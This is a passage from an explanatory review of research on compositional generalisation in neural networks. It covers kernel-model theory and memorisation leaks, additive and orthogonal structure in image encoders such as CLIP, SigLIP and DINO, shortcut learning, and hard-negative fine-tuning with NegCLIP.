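This follows from splitting each training example's similarity to the input into terms. Every example has a similarity of at least κ₀. Examples of the same colour as the input have an extra κ₁ − κ₀, and so do examples of the same shape. An example that matches in both has a further κ₂ − 2κ₁ + κ₀. The model multiplies each similarity by the example's a_i and adds up the results. The κ₀ terms add up to a constant, the colour terms to a number that depends only on the input's colour, and the shape terms to a number that depends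 only on its shape. The terms for matching in both add up to f₁₂, which is zero for a new combination because no training example has both its colour and its shape.

Lippl and Stachenfeld call this property conjunction-wise additivity. When an input has three or more parts, the model also adds a value for each partial conjunction, such as a colour with a size, that occurred in training.

The f₁₂ term lets the model fit any training labels, which a linear readout from the four-place code can't do. But for inputs with two parts, the model can generalise to new combinations only if their correct answers are sums of one value per part.

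| Task with two parts | Values that give the right answer on new combinations |
|---|---|
| Add two hidden numbers | The number behind each symbol |
| Decide which of two items ranks higher | The rank of the first item, minus the rank of the second |
| Decide whether two statements are both true | 1 for each true statement, minus a constant of 1.5 |
| Multiply two hidden numbers | None |
| Decide whether two items belong to the same group | None |

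The last task is transitive equivalence. Suppose items A, B and C form one group, and D, E and F form another. The model trains on some of the pairs, and should infer from "A goes with B" and "B goes with C" that A goes with C. Let a positive output mean "same group". If the new pairs include A–C, D–F, A–F and D–C, the first two should get positive outputs and the last two negative ones. But the outputs for the first two have the same total as those for the last two, f₁(A) + f₁(D) + f₂(C) + f₂(F). For the same reason, adding a colour value to a shape value can't separate red circles and blue squares from red squares and blue circles. The model can use f₁₂ to get every training pair right, but its accuracy on new pairs stays at chance. A kernel model can solve ranking, even though ranking also involves chains of pairs (A beats B, B beats C).

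### The memorisation leak

A kernel model can give wrong answers even when adding is correct. In Lippl and Stachenfeld's symbolic addition task, each of two symbols stands for a whole number from −4 to 4, and the correct output is their sum. Suppose the model is trained only on the pairs that contain a 0, which make up 17 of the 81 possible pairs. It learns that 3 + 0 is 3 and 0 + 4 is 4, and the test includes 3 + 4. The compositional solution gives the symbol for 3 a value of 3, while the memorised one stores a 3 for the pair "3, 0". Both solutions fit the training data perfectly.

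The mixture that the model learns depends on representational salience, which measures how strongly the representation encodes a part or conjunction beyond what its smaller pieces already account for. For inputs with two parts, the salience of each single part is

S = (κ₁ − κ₀) / (κ₂ − κ₀)

and the salience of the conjunction is 1 − 2S, so the three saliences add up to 1. In a code that contains only the parts, S is 0.5 and the conjunction has a salience of 0. In a pure table of conjunctions, S is 0.

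When S = 0.4, the conjunction has a salience of 0.2. In this training set, the least-norm readout divides each answer between the part and the conjunction in proportion to their saliences, 2 to 1. For 3 + 0, it assigns 2 to the symbol for 3 and 1 to the pair, and for 0 + 4, it assigns about 2.67 to the symbol for 4 and 1.33 to the pair. The model gets every training answer exactly right, but 3 + 4 has no stored pair, so it adds 2 and 2.67 and answers about 4.7.

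Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak. They prove that the output for new pairs is always the true sum multiplied by

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

where p is the number of values that occur with every possible partner in training. The proof assumes that these values average zero, and that all the values in the task do too. In the example only 0 occurs with every partner, so p = 1 and m = 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67.

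Now suppose that −1, 0 and 1 all occur with every partner, so that p = 3 and the training set has 45 pairs. Then m = 1.2/1.4, or about 0.86, and the model answers 3 + 4 with about 6. The value for the symbol 3 now helps fit several training pairs, 3 + (−1), 3 + 0 and 3 + 1, while a stored value for a pair helps fit only one. Putting more of the answer into the symbol's value is therefore now the more efficient way to fit the data. The leak disappears completely only if S = 0.5.

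The formula depends on how many numbers occurred in training, but not on which ones. Training on −4 and 4 therefore leads to the same distortion as training on −1 and 1, although the model only has to interpolate in the first case and has to extrapolate in the second.

In a random network, S depends on depth. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that as a random network with ReLU units (which output zero for any negative input) gets deeper, the salience of the full conjunction approaches 1 and all the others approach 0. Each layer changes the cosine similarity u of two inputs to

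u + (√(1 − u²) − u·arccos u) / π

This makes all inputs more similar to each other, especially the least similar ones. In the four-place code, two inputs that share no parts have a similarity of 0, and two that share one part have a similarity of 0.5. These rise to 0.32 and 0.61 after one layer, and to 0.60 and 0.74 after three. An input's similarity to itself remains 1. Sharing a part therefore adds a smaller fraction of the similarity that being identical adds, and S falls from 0.5 to 0.43 and then to 0.34. With p = 1, a readout from the first layer would give about 5.2 for 3 + 4, and a readout from the third would give about 3.6. In the limit, all different combinations are equally similar to each other, and the network becomes a lookup table.

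### A shortcut that fits two thirds of the training data

The leak in symbolic addition shrinks the answers but keeps them in the right order. Adding a shortcut makes the distortion worse. Suppose blue circles labelled A are added to a training set of red circles labelled A and blue squares labelled B, a design Lippl and Stachenfeld call partial exposure. Shape now predicts every label, and colour predicts the label for two of the three combinations. If the model's scores on the training pictures are +1 or −1, its score for the new red square is −2S²/(1 − 2S²) (taking κ₀ = 0 and κ₂ = 1). This is −1 when S = 0.5 but only −0.47 when S = 0.4. The second score still gives the correct label, but it is much closer to the boundary because the least-norm solution relies partly on colour and stores the blue circle as an exception.

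In the third task, context dependence, the model can rely entirely on the shortcut. Each input has a context and two features. The first feature determines the input's category (1 or 2) in context 1, and the second feature determines it in context 2. Each feature has six possible values, three for each category. In the test inputs, the first feature indicates category 2 and the second indicates category 1, so the model has to use the feature that the context specifies.

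In the hardest split, CD-3, the training set contains none of the nine feature pairs of this kind, which leaves 27 inputs in each context. In context 1, the first feature indicates category 1 in 18 of them, and in context 2, the second feature indicates category 2 in 18. The rule "context 1 means category 1, context 2 means category 2" therefore classifies two thirds of the training data correctly without using either feature. This shortcut misclassifies every test input. In context 1, for instance, the first feature indicates category 2, but the shortcut predicts category 1.

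The next split, CD-2, leaves out only four of the nine feature pairs. Each context then has 32 training inputs, and the context rule is right on 18 of them, or 9/16. CD-1 leaves out a single pair, which lowers the rule's accuracy to 18/35, barely better than guessing.

The theorem allows a kernel model to solve this task. The test inputs contain new pairs of features, but each feature has occurred with each context in training. The model can store the correct category for each pairing of context 1 with a first feature and each pairing of context 2 with a second feature, and assign zero to all other pairings. The sum is then correct for every test input.

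Whether the model finds this solution depends on the representation. Lippl and Stachenfeld found that, for a given split, each kernel model classified either all of the test inputs correctly or none of them. On CD-3, the models succeeded only if pairs had high salience relative to single parts. In the models that failed, the largest weights were on the context alone and on the conjunction of all three parts. These models had learned the context rule and memorised the training examples that contradicted it. On CD-2 and CD-1, a much wider range of representations succeeded, and only those with very low salience for pairs failed.

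Depth has a more complicated effect here than in symbolic addition. As a random network gets deeper, the salience of pairs first rises and then falls, while the salience of the full conjunction keeps rising. Salience at a given depth also varies with the type of unit. Two networks that both start from perfectly separated parts can therefore score 100% and 0% on the same test. Lippl and Stachenfeld suggest that this sensitivity to depth and unit type might explain why studies have disagreed about the benefits of disentangled representations.

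### Tests on image networks

Lippl and Stachenfeld then trained ordinary deep networks on the same tasks, using pictures instead of symbols. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they used convolutional networks. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they used ResNets, which are convolutional networks in which each block adds a correction to its input, and vision transformers (ViTs), which split an image into patches and compare the patches with one another. Each input contained two or three pictures as separate channels, and the code could place them directly on top of one another or some distance apart. Training changed every layer, so these networks did not have to behave like kernel models.

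A sum of values for the parts and for the conjunctions in the training data predicted the networks' outputs on new combinations well. For the convolutional networks on the context dependence task, this sum generally explained more than 95% of the variance, though less when the digits were close together.

On symbolic addition, the predictions for new pairs were too small by a roughly constant factor, as the formula implies. The relationship was noisier for the ResNets and ViTs. Lippl and Stachenfeld estimated this factor by fitting a line to the predictions, and then tested what changed its slope:

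- *Distance between the pictures.* A convolutional filter that covers parts of two digits responds to the combination, so digits that are close together should have a more conjunctive representation. Measurements inside the convolutional networks confirmed this, and moving the digits apart made the slope steeper. The effect was much weaker in the ViTs. The ResNets and ViTs also did not fit their training data perfectly, which may have affected their results.
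- *Number of training values.* The slope got steeper as p increased, as the formula implies.
- *Depth.* Convolutional networks with more fully connected layers at the end generalised worse, as the theory implies for a more conjunctive representation.
- *Interpolation and extrapolation.* The formula gives the same slope for both. This held for the smaller training sets but failed at p = 4, where training on −2, −1, 1 and 2 gave a smaller slope than training on −4, −3, 3 and 4.

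Lippl and Stachenfeld trained fully connected ReLU networks on symbols rather than pictures. These networks departed from the formula more clearly, interpolating better than they extrapolated. After training on −4 and 4, they got all the new sums right, but after training on −2 and 2, they were right only between those numbers.

On context dependence, the image networks scored above chance on CD-1 and CD-2 but below chance on CD-3, as they would if they used the context shortcut. When the digits were close together, the convolutional networks put less weight on the context. Their accuracy rose to about 50% on CD-3 but fell on the two easier splits. A shift from the shortcut to memorisation would explain both changes in accuracy.

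### Where the theory stops applying

The main limit Lippl and Stachenfeld acknowledge is that their model learns with a fixed representation. The salience in their convolutional networks changed substantially during training, so the theory does not strictly apply to them. Networks with a higher initial salience for single parts generally had a steeper slope, but the size of the difference did not match the formula. Lippl and Stachenfeld therefore claim to explain qualitative patterns and offer no quantitative bounds for deep networks.

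Learning new features can also remove the restriction to sums. In one experiment, ReLU networks with one hidden layer were trained on transitive equivalence, starting from either large or tiny weights. The networks with large starting weights, whose internal representation hardly changes during training, failed on new pairs. Those with tiny starting weights had to change their representation a lot, and they generalised correctly. Training from tiny weights favours solutions that use few units, so a single unit came to respond to several overlapping pairs, such as A–B and B–C. Because that unit had the same weights for A, B and C, it also responded to A–C, which was not in the training data. Convolutional networks could also generalise this way with pictures of digits, but only if the digits were some distance apart.

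However, feature learning did not remove the shortcut. The ReLU networks that started from tiny weights still failed on CD-3 because of the context rule. The inability to solve transitive equivalence is a limit of kernel models, but relying on a cue that fits most of the training data seems to be a more general problem.

Real representations also violate the assumption that similarity depends only on the number of shared parts. Lippl and Stachenfeld examined 1,800 models that other researchers had trained to produce disentangled representations of simple shapes. Averaged over many versions of each task, readouts from these models were still close to additive, and none could systematically solve transitive equivalence. But higher salience for single parts did not reduce the error on symbolic addition, although it should have according to the formula. Nearby positions probably have similar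 vectors in these models, which gives the readout another basis for generalising. The theorem about sums therefore seems more robust than the formula for the leak.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for compositional generalisation in networks outside the kernel setting. The paper presents this condition as complementary to the kernel theory and does not assume compositionally structured inputs.

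Lippl and Stachenfeld did not test very large models such as large language models. Cheng and Lippl (2026) have since filled part of that gap in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, which studies a ranking task with an exception. They use nine items in order, and train on neighbouring pairs (1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and so on) plus one pair that breaks the order, 6 beats 4. Items 4, 5 and 6 therefore form a loop, as in rock, paper, scissors. A model should memorise the loop and still infer that 1 beats 3 and that 3 beats 7.

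A kernel model compares new pairs by subtracting one learned rank from the other. For training pairs it also uses a stored value, because no set of ranks can produce a loop. The model can't memorise the exception if its representation contains only parts, and with only conjunctions it is a lookup table that can't rank anything. With both, it can memorise and generalise, but the exception distorts the ranks. Smaller weights mean ranks closer to zero, so the items before the loop move down and the items after it move up. If conjunctions are salient enough, item 3 ends up below item 7, and the model gets that comparison wrong every time. The same happens with a strong penalty on large weights, although such penalties often help on ordinary test data.

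Cheng and Lippl looked for these errors in four language models from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen3.5 families, each with one to four billion weights. They fine-tuned the models on questions about which of two sports teams or poker hands was likely to win. The models learned rankings that had no exceptions and generalised them well. When the ranking had an exception, they were still generally above chance on comparisons within one side of the loop. Results on comparisons across the loop were inconsistent, and some models scored below 50%.

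In one set of runs, Cheng and Lippl trained only the final linear layer and varied the penalty on changes to its weights. As the penalty grew, the models became systematically wrong about items 3 and 7 but never fell below chance on items 1 and 3. This matches the theory, but a pretrained model is itself a kernel model when only its last layer is trained, so the match mainly shows that the assumption about similarities is a tolerable approximation. Full fine-tuning is a harder test because every layer can change. In those runs, lengthening the ordered sections reduced performance more than lengthening the loop did, which also matches the theory. Cheng and Lippl fully fine-tuned only the two smaller models.

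## What image encoders need in order to recognise new combinations

Lippl and Stachenfeld took a representation as given and worked out what a readout could learn from it. Uselis and colleagues instead assumed that readouts recognise every new combination, and derived what the image encoder's vectors must look like for that to be possible. The task they studied is simpler than adding numbers or following a context, because the readout only has to name the concepts in a picture, such as its colour and shape.

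### Three requirements

Photographs of a person on a cat are much rarer than photographs of a cat on a person. A CLIP-type model uses the same vector for the prompt "a photo of a person" in both cases, and it has to recognise the person correctly with that vector even if its training data contained nothing like the rare picture.

To turn this into a grid, describe each photograph by three yes-or-no concepts: whether it contains a cat, whether it contains a person, and whether the scene is outdoors. That makes eight combinations. A linear readout has one set of weights for each concept. Uselis and colleagues require three things of it:

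- *Divisibility.* For each of the eight combinations, there must be some vector that the readout would label with that combination. This can fail for lack of room. If the image vectors had only two dimensions, the boundary between "yes" and "no" for each concept would be a straight line. Three lines cut a plane into at most seven regions, so at least one combination would have no region.
- *Transferability.* After training on any valid training set, the readout must label all eight combinations correctly. If no training photograph shows a cat and a person together outdoors, the readout must still find both in a photograph that does.
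- *Stability.* Readouts trained on different valid sets must give the same probabilities for every picture. If one set leads to a 90% probability that a photograph contains a person, another set can't lead to 60%, although both readouts would give the right answer.

The argument about lines in a plane extends to any number of concepts. To recognise k concepts, linear readouts need vectors with at least k dimensions, however many values each concept has. Ten concepts with ten values each could in principle fit into ten dimensions, far fewer than the 512 in the smallest CLIP model in the study. If every correct prompt must get one fixed score and every wrong prompt another, the minimum rises to 1 + k(n − 1), where n is the number of values per concept. In this example, that is 91 dimensions.

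### Why the vectors must be sums

From the three requirements, Uselis and colleagues derive two properties of the image vectors. The first is linear factorisation, which means that the vector of a picture is a sum with one term for each concept:

z = u₁(c₁) + u₂(c₂) + … + u_k(c_k)

Here c₁ is the picture's value for concept 1, and u₁(c₁) is the vector for that value. The other property is orthogonality across concepts. The step from "no person" to "person", u(person) − u(no person), must be perpendicular to the step from "no cat" to "cat". The vectors for values of a single concept, such as red, blue and green, can lie at any angle to one another.

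The four-place code for red, blue, circle and square has both properties. Changing blue to red adds (1, −1, 0, 0) to the code, changing square to circle adds (0, 0, 1, −1), and the dot product of these two vectors is zero.

The proof relies on a known fact about gradient descent. When a linear readout can separate two classes, training on the usual classification loss (cross-entropy) moves it towards the maximum-margin boundary, which keeps as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides. The argument then goes as follows:

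1. Take a training set of four photographs: an empty indoor scene, and three others that differ from it only by a cat, by a person, or by being outdoors. Only one of them contains a person. It must therefore lie exactly on the edge of the margin, where the score is +1 by convention.
2. In other valid training sets, a different photograph is the only one with a person. By stability, all these sets lead to the same readout. Every photograph with a person therefore scores exactly +1, whatever else it shows, and every photograph without one scores −1.
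3. Some algebra then shows that the nearest point on the other side of the margin is always the photograph that differs only in the person. The step between these two vectors is parallel to the weights of the "person" readout and has the same length everywhere. So adding a person changes the vector by the same amount whether or not there is a cat, which makes the vector a sum.
4. Adding a cat leaves the "person" score unchanged. The step for "cat" is therefore perpendicular to the weights for "person", and so to the step for "person".

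### How many combinations the readout needs

The result covers two rules for valid training sets. Under one rule, any set of 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations is valid, which is just over half the grid. Under the other, a valid set has only 1 + k combinations, but they must be one anchor and k others that each differ from it in a single concept.

| Yes-or-no concepts | All combinations | Any set of this size | Anchor plus single changes |
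|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 513 | 11 |

Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse. If the vectors are sums with perpendicular steps, then gradient descent on any of these training sets produces readouts that are correct and identical on the whole grid. This is because the shortest gap between photographs with and without a person is between two that differ in nothing else, since any further difference adds length at a right angle. One such pair in the training set is therefore enough to fix the "person" readout. The eight photographs form four pairs that differ only in the person, so any five of them include both members of at least one pair. The set of four contains the right pairs by design.

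This converse is consistent with the earlier finding that separated parts are not sufficient, because it includes a condition on the data. With two colours and two shapes, either rule requires three of the four combinations. A training set of red circles and blue squares contains only two, so the theorem does not apply to it.

### What the proof assumes

The readout must be linear and trained by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, every concept must have exactly two values, and stability must hold exactly. The encoder also stays fixed while different training sets produce different readouts. In practice, developers train an encoder once on a single dataset, and Uselis and colleagues list this mismatch as a limitation.

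Exact stability is the strongest of these assumptions, and the conclusion does not follow without it. Uselis and colleagues construct sets of vectors that linear readouts classify perfectly but that cannot be written as sums of per-concept vectors. Some of these vectors lie extremely close to a boundary, so a slight change in the readout would misclassify them. But the counterexamples drop transferability as well as stability, because they only require that some readout classifies every combination correctly.

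Transfer can hold without stability. Suppose an encoder maps four photographs to the corners of a square: neither animal nor person at (0, 0), a cat at (1, 0), a person at (0, 1), and both at (1, 1). The last vector is the sum of the cat and person vectors. Moving it to (1.2, 1.1) breaks that exact sum. Maximum-margin readouts trained on any three of the photographs still label the fourth correctly, so transfer holds, but stability fails because the boundaries tilt differently depending on which three are in the training set.

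A label is correct as long as the vector falls on the right side of a boundary, so the vector can depart somewhat from the sum. How far it can depart, particularly with many concepts, is an open question that Uselis and colleagues leave to future work. They state in their title that compositional generalisation "requires" linear, orthogonal representations. This is true under their definition, which includes stable probabilities, but too strong if only correct labels are needed.

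The grid leaves out binding, so a cat on a person and a person on a cat fall in the same cell if both scenes are outdoors. An encoder could give them identical vectors and still meet all three requirements. "Who is on top" could be added as a fourth concept, but a scene with many objects would need a separate concept for every relation between every pair.

### How close CLIP, SigLIP and DINO come

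Uselis and colleagues then measured how much of this structure existing encoders have. They tested several versions of CLIP, the SigLIP family (CLIP-type models with a different loss) and the DINO family (encoders trained on images without captions). The pictures came mainly from three datasets that cover every combination of their concepts. One, PUG-Animal, has 39,168 pictures, showing 68 animals on 64 backgrounds in three sizes and three textures.

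To estimate the vector for a concept value, they average the vectors of all pictures that have this value. The method comes from *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera and colleagues, 2023), which had already reported linear structure of this kind in vision-language models. They then calculate how well the sums reproduce the real vectors:

R² = 1 − (squared distance from each vector to its sum) / (squared distance from each vector to the mean)

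Both distances are totals over all pictures, and an R² of 1 means that every vector is exactly a sum. Before calculating R², they keep only the directions that linear readouts for the concepts use and rescale them to have equal variance. Otherwise a few dominant directions can inflate the score. In one of their constructed examples, the vectors carry no information about the second of two concepts, yet R² is 0.991 before rescaling and 0.564 after. Since even the lower score is far from zero, a score means little without a baseline.

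The pretrained encoders scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and the random baseline scored between 0.12 and 0.42 depending on the dataset. Every encoder beat the baseline on every dataset. The vectors are therefore partly sums, but a good deal of their variation can't be explained that way.

The steps for different concepts were close to perpendicular, with an average absolute cosine of 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 for an untrained network. Two steps within the same concept had a cosine of about 0.54.

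The link between R² and generalisation was measured with linear readouts trained on 10% of the combinations and tested on another 10%. Encoders with a higher R² were more accurate on the new combinations in all three datasets. The pattern held for many other training set sizes, though it flattened where accuracy was already near its maximum. An untrained version of CLIP had the lowest R² and accuracy, although its vectors were as long as those of the trained version.

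This is a correlation across models, and the study didn't test whether changing an encoder's R² changes its accuracy. A better encoder could score higher on both for some other reason. Some of the constructed counterexamples also reach 100% accuracy with an R² as low as 0.32. So R² is probably useful for comparing similar encoders, but a low score doesn't prove that an encoder will fail.

### More pictures or more combinations

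The theorem doesn't explain how an encoder would come to have this structure. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) had looked at this question a year earlier in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* They trained networks from scratch on two concepts at a time, such as digit and colour. Each concept had n values, and each value appeared in k of the training combinations. With n = 10 and k = 2, for example, the training set covered 20 of the 100 combinations. Other properties, such as position, varied freely. The network was a ResNet-50 with one linear readout for each concept. They selected the version of each network that did best on the test set, which biases the results in the network's favour.

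When the training data had three values per concept and showed each value in two combinations, the networks were nearly perfect on familiar combinations and worse on new ones. Accuracy at recognising handwritten digits fell by about 78 percentage points when the digits appeared in colours they had not been paired with in training. The drop was only 17 points for object colour in one dataset and 3 points for orientation in another.

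Accuracy on the digits is about 22%, below the 33% expected from guessing among three, which is a sign of a shortcut. The network might be using colour to rule out digits. If red occurred in training only with 0 and 1, then red is evidence against 2, and a network that uses this evidence will get every red 2 wrong.

They then varied the amount of data and its diversity separately. To test the effect of amount, they used three values per concept and one combination per value, and increased the training set fourfold, from 7,500 to 30,000 pictures in two of the datasets. Accuracy on new combinations remained 60 to 80 points below accuracy on familiar ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because one combination per value is the diagonal design, which leaves the labels ambiguous however many pictures there are. The experiment confirms that more pictures can't replace missing combinations,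 but it doesn't show whether more pictures would help if training covered more combinations.

Accuracy on new combinations rose with the diversity of the training set. It was higher when the networks saw more combinations of the same values, and also when each concept had more values and only one combination per value was missing, although the total number of pictures stayed the same. This is probably because the shortcut becomes less useful. Knowing the colour narrows down the digit a lot if each colour lacks one digit out of three, but very little if it lacks one out of ten. The share of the grid in the training set also rises in this comparison, from two thirds to nine tenths.

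Uselis and colleagues describe three phases as the share of combinations in training grows:

| Share of combinations in training | Can a linear readout find the concepts, if trained on all combinations? | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Partly (below 80%) | About chance |
| 25–75% | Yes (100%) | 60–80% |
| Above 75% | Yes | Above 90% on most datasets |

The vectors were close to sums of concept vectors only in the last phase, when R² was above 0.8 and cosines between concepts were below 0.2. In the middle phase, the vectors already contained the information about both concepts, and a readout trained on every combination could recover it. But the readout that the network learned from its training combinations often failed on the others. This fits the theory, in which a readout can transfer to new combinations if the vectors are sums, but separability alone is not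 enough.

Training on three quarters of all combinations is impractical when the grid has billions of cells. The same paper proves that the readout needs far fewer. If the vectors are exact sums and the concept vectors are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough to get every other combination right. The combinations also have to link up. If half the colours occurred only with half the shapes, and the other colours only with the other shapes, it would be impossible to tell whether a difference between the two groups came from colour or shape. The encoder in these experiments therefore needed many combinations to develop the structure, but a readout from an encoder that already had it would need few.

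The 2025 paper also tested whether pretraining gives the encoder this structure. When trained on two combinations per value, readouts based on CLIP or DINOv2 exceeded 90% accuracy for some concepts, such as the background in PUG-Animal. CLIP was better for colours, and DINOv2 for shape, size and orientation. No encoder was close to perfect for every concept, and all of them improved with more combinations. Pretrained encoders may fall short partly because web data is less diverse than its size suggests. In LAION-400M, a public dataset of 400 million captioned images, most pairings of common adjectives and nouns never occur. "Melted apple", for example, is rare or absent.

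### CLIP trained on photographs and drawings

The networks in those experiments learned from very simple labelled pictures. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP from scratch for *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* Their two concepts are the class of an object and the style of the picture, which they call its domain. They ask, for example, whether a model that has seen photographs of cats and dogs, but sketches only of cats, can recognise a sketch of a dog.

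They started from collections of captioned photographs, with about half a million to ten million pictures, and added clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and "quickdraw" images (very rough drawings). They kept the total amount of data comparable, so that only the mixture changed. The test always used the same classes in the same style. For sketches, the results were:

| Training data | Accuracy on sketches of the test classes |
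|---|---|
| Photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and the four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Photographs, and sketches of other classes | 19.2% |
| Photographs, the four other styles, and sketches of other classes | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of the test classes | 44.3% |

Adding other styles raised accuracy by about 10 points, which supports the claim about diversity, although some styles slightly reduced accuracy. Surprisingly, sketches of other classes didn't help. A model that had never seen a sketch did slightly better than one that had seen sketches of some of the answer options.

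Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to treat every sketch as one of the classes it had seen sketched, which is the same kind of shortcut as treating red as evidence against 2. To test this, they replaced the training sketches with sketches of classes that were not among the answer options. Accuracy rose from 19.2% to 27.1% without the other styles, and from 28.1% to 36.9% with them. The result supports their explanation, but it doesn't show that the shortcut was gone. A model could still associate sketches with the classes it had seen sketched, but be unable to give those answers because they were not among the options. The replacement sketches also came from a different dataset, which may itself have affected accuracy.

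CLIP failed more clearly on quickdraw images. With all the other styles in the training data, it recognised 50.7% of quickdraw images from classes it had seen in that style, but only 1.7% from classes it had not. Half of the training captions named the style ("a quickdraw of a dog"), which might have led the model to represent these images separately from others. Kempf and colleagues therefore retrained it with captions that never mentioned style. The final vectors of quickdraw images moved closer to those of other images, but accuracy on the classes not seen as quickdraws fell to 0.7%.

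They then looked at the layers before the final vector. For each class and style, they identified the units that contributed most to the model's answer and the earlier units that most influenced those, which together are called a circuit. They compared the circuit for quickdraw dogs, for example, with the circuits for dogs in other styles. Quickdraw circuits shared fewer units with the others, and their overall similarity score was 0.218, compared with 0.268 among the other styles.

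If the model handles quickdraw images with separate circuits, these can work for the classes it saw as quickdraws in training but be useless for other classes. To recognise a class it hasn't seen in this style, the model would have to use what it learned about that class from photographs and paintings. This explains the numbers well, and it's a reason not to judge an encoder by its final vectors alone. But the difference between 0.218 and 0.268 is small, and the study didn't alter any circuits to test whether more sharing would improve accuracy. Quickdraw images also look very different from the others, which could cause both the separate circuits and the failure.

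### Building the structure in

Collecting images of more combinations is expensive, and some combinations are almost impossible to photograph. Another approach is to change the network or its training method so that the network separates the parts of a combination even when the training data doesn't require this.

An image encoder can represent an object and its background separately and still be misled by the background. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) examined 300,000 composite pictures, each made of an object and a background, and found that for CLIP and SigLIP 2, the vector of the whole scene was close to a sum of vectors for the object and the background. The background therefore remains strongly present in the scene's vector, and the paper suggests that this may explain the models' mistakes with misleading backgrounds.

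A closely related ICML 2026 paper, *Compositional by Design*, uses this additive structure to make representations insensitive to the background. Its method, Background-invariant Anchor Pre-training (BAP), uses only synthetic data. The paper tests BAP on Waterbirds, a dataset of water birds and land birds on backgrounds of water or land. The hardest version repeats the diagonal design, with every water bird in training on water and every land bird on land. A model that uses only the background would score 0% on water birds on land. According to the paper, BAP's accuracy exceeds 90% even on its worst combination of bird and background.

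Bird photographs paired in this way can't explain that success, so the missing information must come from the synthetic data and from the designers' decision to ignore the background. The method therefore would not help with a shortcut that nobody had identified, and it could hurt performance in a task where the background matters.

Camposampiero and Barbiero changed the network instead, after first comparing more than 5,000 models of standard types on tests of varying difficulty. A test is harder when its items share fewer properties with the most similar training item. If the test item is a small blue cube, an easy test leaves only small blue cubes out of training, which still includes small blue balls and large blue cubes. A hard test also leaves out combinations of two properties, so the most similar training item may share only one. For most models and datasets, accuracy fell as items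 shared fewer properties, even though the amount of training data and the number of combinations in it stayed the same. A network that stores "small cube" as a single unit can pass the easy test, but it can't pass a test when its training data contains no small cubes.

The most direct remedy is to give every property its own sub-network, so that colour and shape, for example, are recognised using separate weights. But this adds about 600% more weights, so a network of 25 million would grow to 175 million. Camposampiero and Barbiero propose Attribute Invariant Networks, whose architecture favours compositional generalisation and adds only 16%, which would bring the same network to 29 million. They report a 23.43% improvement in accuracy over the baseline models.

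The method adds too few weights to give each property a full network of its own, so complete separation is apparently not necessary for a large gain. However, it requires the properties to be specified. Camposampiero and Barbiero trained and tested on datasets in which every picture has a label for each relevant property. The captions used to train CLIP-type models don't label each property, and usually mention only some of what is in the picture.

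## Fine-tuning CLIP on captions that are almost right

Labelling every property in every picture takes a lot of work, but a program can easily generate wrong captions. For example, it can swap two nouns to turn "the horse is eating the grass" into "the grass is eating the horse". Researchers have fine-tuned CLIP on such captions, called hard negatives, hoping that learning to reject them would teach the model which word goes with which object. Scores on tests built from the same kind of caption rose a lot, but later studies traced much of the rise to a new shortcut.

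### Why a list of objects is enough

In training, CLIP can match an image to its caption just by recognising the parts, unless the batch contains another caption with the same parts rearranged. A bag-of-words model uses text in this way, as an unordered collection of words.

Ignoring word order barely raises such a model's training loss. Suppose a batch contains an image of a horse eating grass, its caption, and the rival caption "the grass is eating the horse". A bag-of-words model would give both captions the same score, so the fraction in the loss formula could be at most ½, and the loss for that image would be at least log 2, or about 0.69. But if only one image in 10,000 has such a rival caption, ignoring word order adds just 0.00007 to the average loss.

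Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, tested how much word order matters for matching images to captions. They used the 5,000 test images of COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 50.3% of the images, and for 34.1% after they shuffled all the words in every caption. Random guessing would be right for 0.02%. For BLIP, another vision-language model, the figures were 81.4% and 69.0%. The paper describes losses like these as marginal. That understates CLIP's loss, which was about a third of its accuracy, but a model that depended on word order would have lost far more.

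In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) showed that this kind of training strongly favours a cue that is sufficient for matching. They added matching, meaningless identifiers to images and their captions, then used these pairs to fine-tune CLIP and to train a smaller model from scratch. Both models learned mainly the identifiers and neglected other information that the images and captions shared. Two methods for reducing shortcuts helped, but neither made the models perform as well as models trained without identifiers. An identifier is an unusually easy cue, so the experiment doesn't show how common shortcuts are in web data. In ordinary captions, the list of objects can also be enough for matching.

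*When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still uses this explanation for why CLIP struggles to distinguish "a dog on the grass" from "a dog not on the grass". Captions with "not" are rare on the internet, so the model seldom has to tell the two apart. The paper notes that larger CLIP and SigLIP models have the same problem.

### ARO and NegCLIP

Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a set of tests called ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), with more than 50,000 cases. In the relation test, a model matches a photograph to one of two captions, such as the two about the horse and the grass. In the attribute test, the captions might be "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". In two further tests, the model chooses among a caption and four scrambled versions of it.

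They also proposed a remedy, NegCLIP, which fine-tunes CLIP on COCO with a modified batch:

1. For each caption, a program makes a hard negative by swapping two nouns, adjectives, verb phrases or other parts.
2. For each image, the program adds one of the three images that CLIP rates as most similar to it, with its captions.
3. Each image now has to pick its own caption from a list that is twice as long, because it includes all the hard negatives. The loss in the other direction, from captions to images, leaves the hard negatives out because no image matches them.

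A bag-of-words model would now have a loss of at least 0.69 on every image, instead of one in thousands.

| ARO test | Chance | CLIP | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 50% | 59% | 80% |
| Attributes | 50% | 62% | 71% |
| Word order (COCO) | 20% | 46% | 86% |
| Word order (Flickr30k) | 20% | 59% | 91% |

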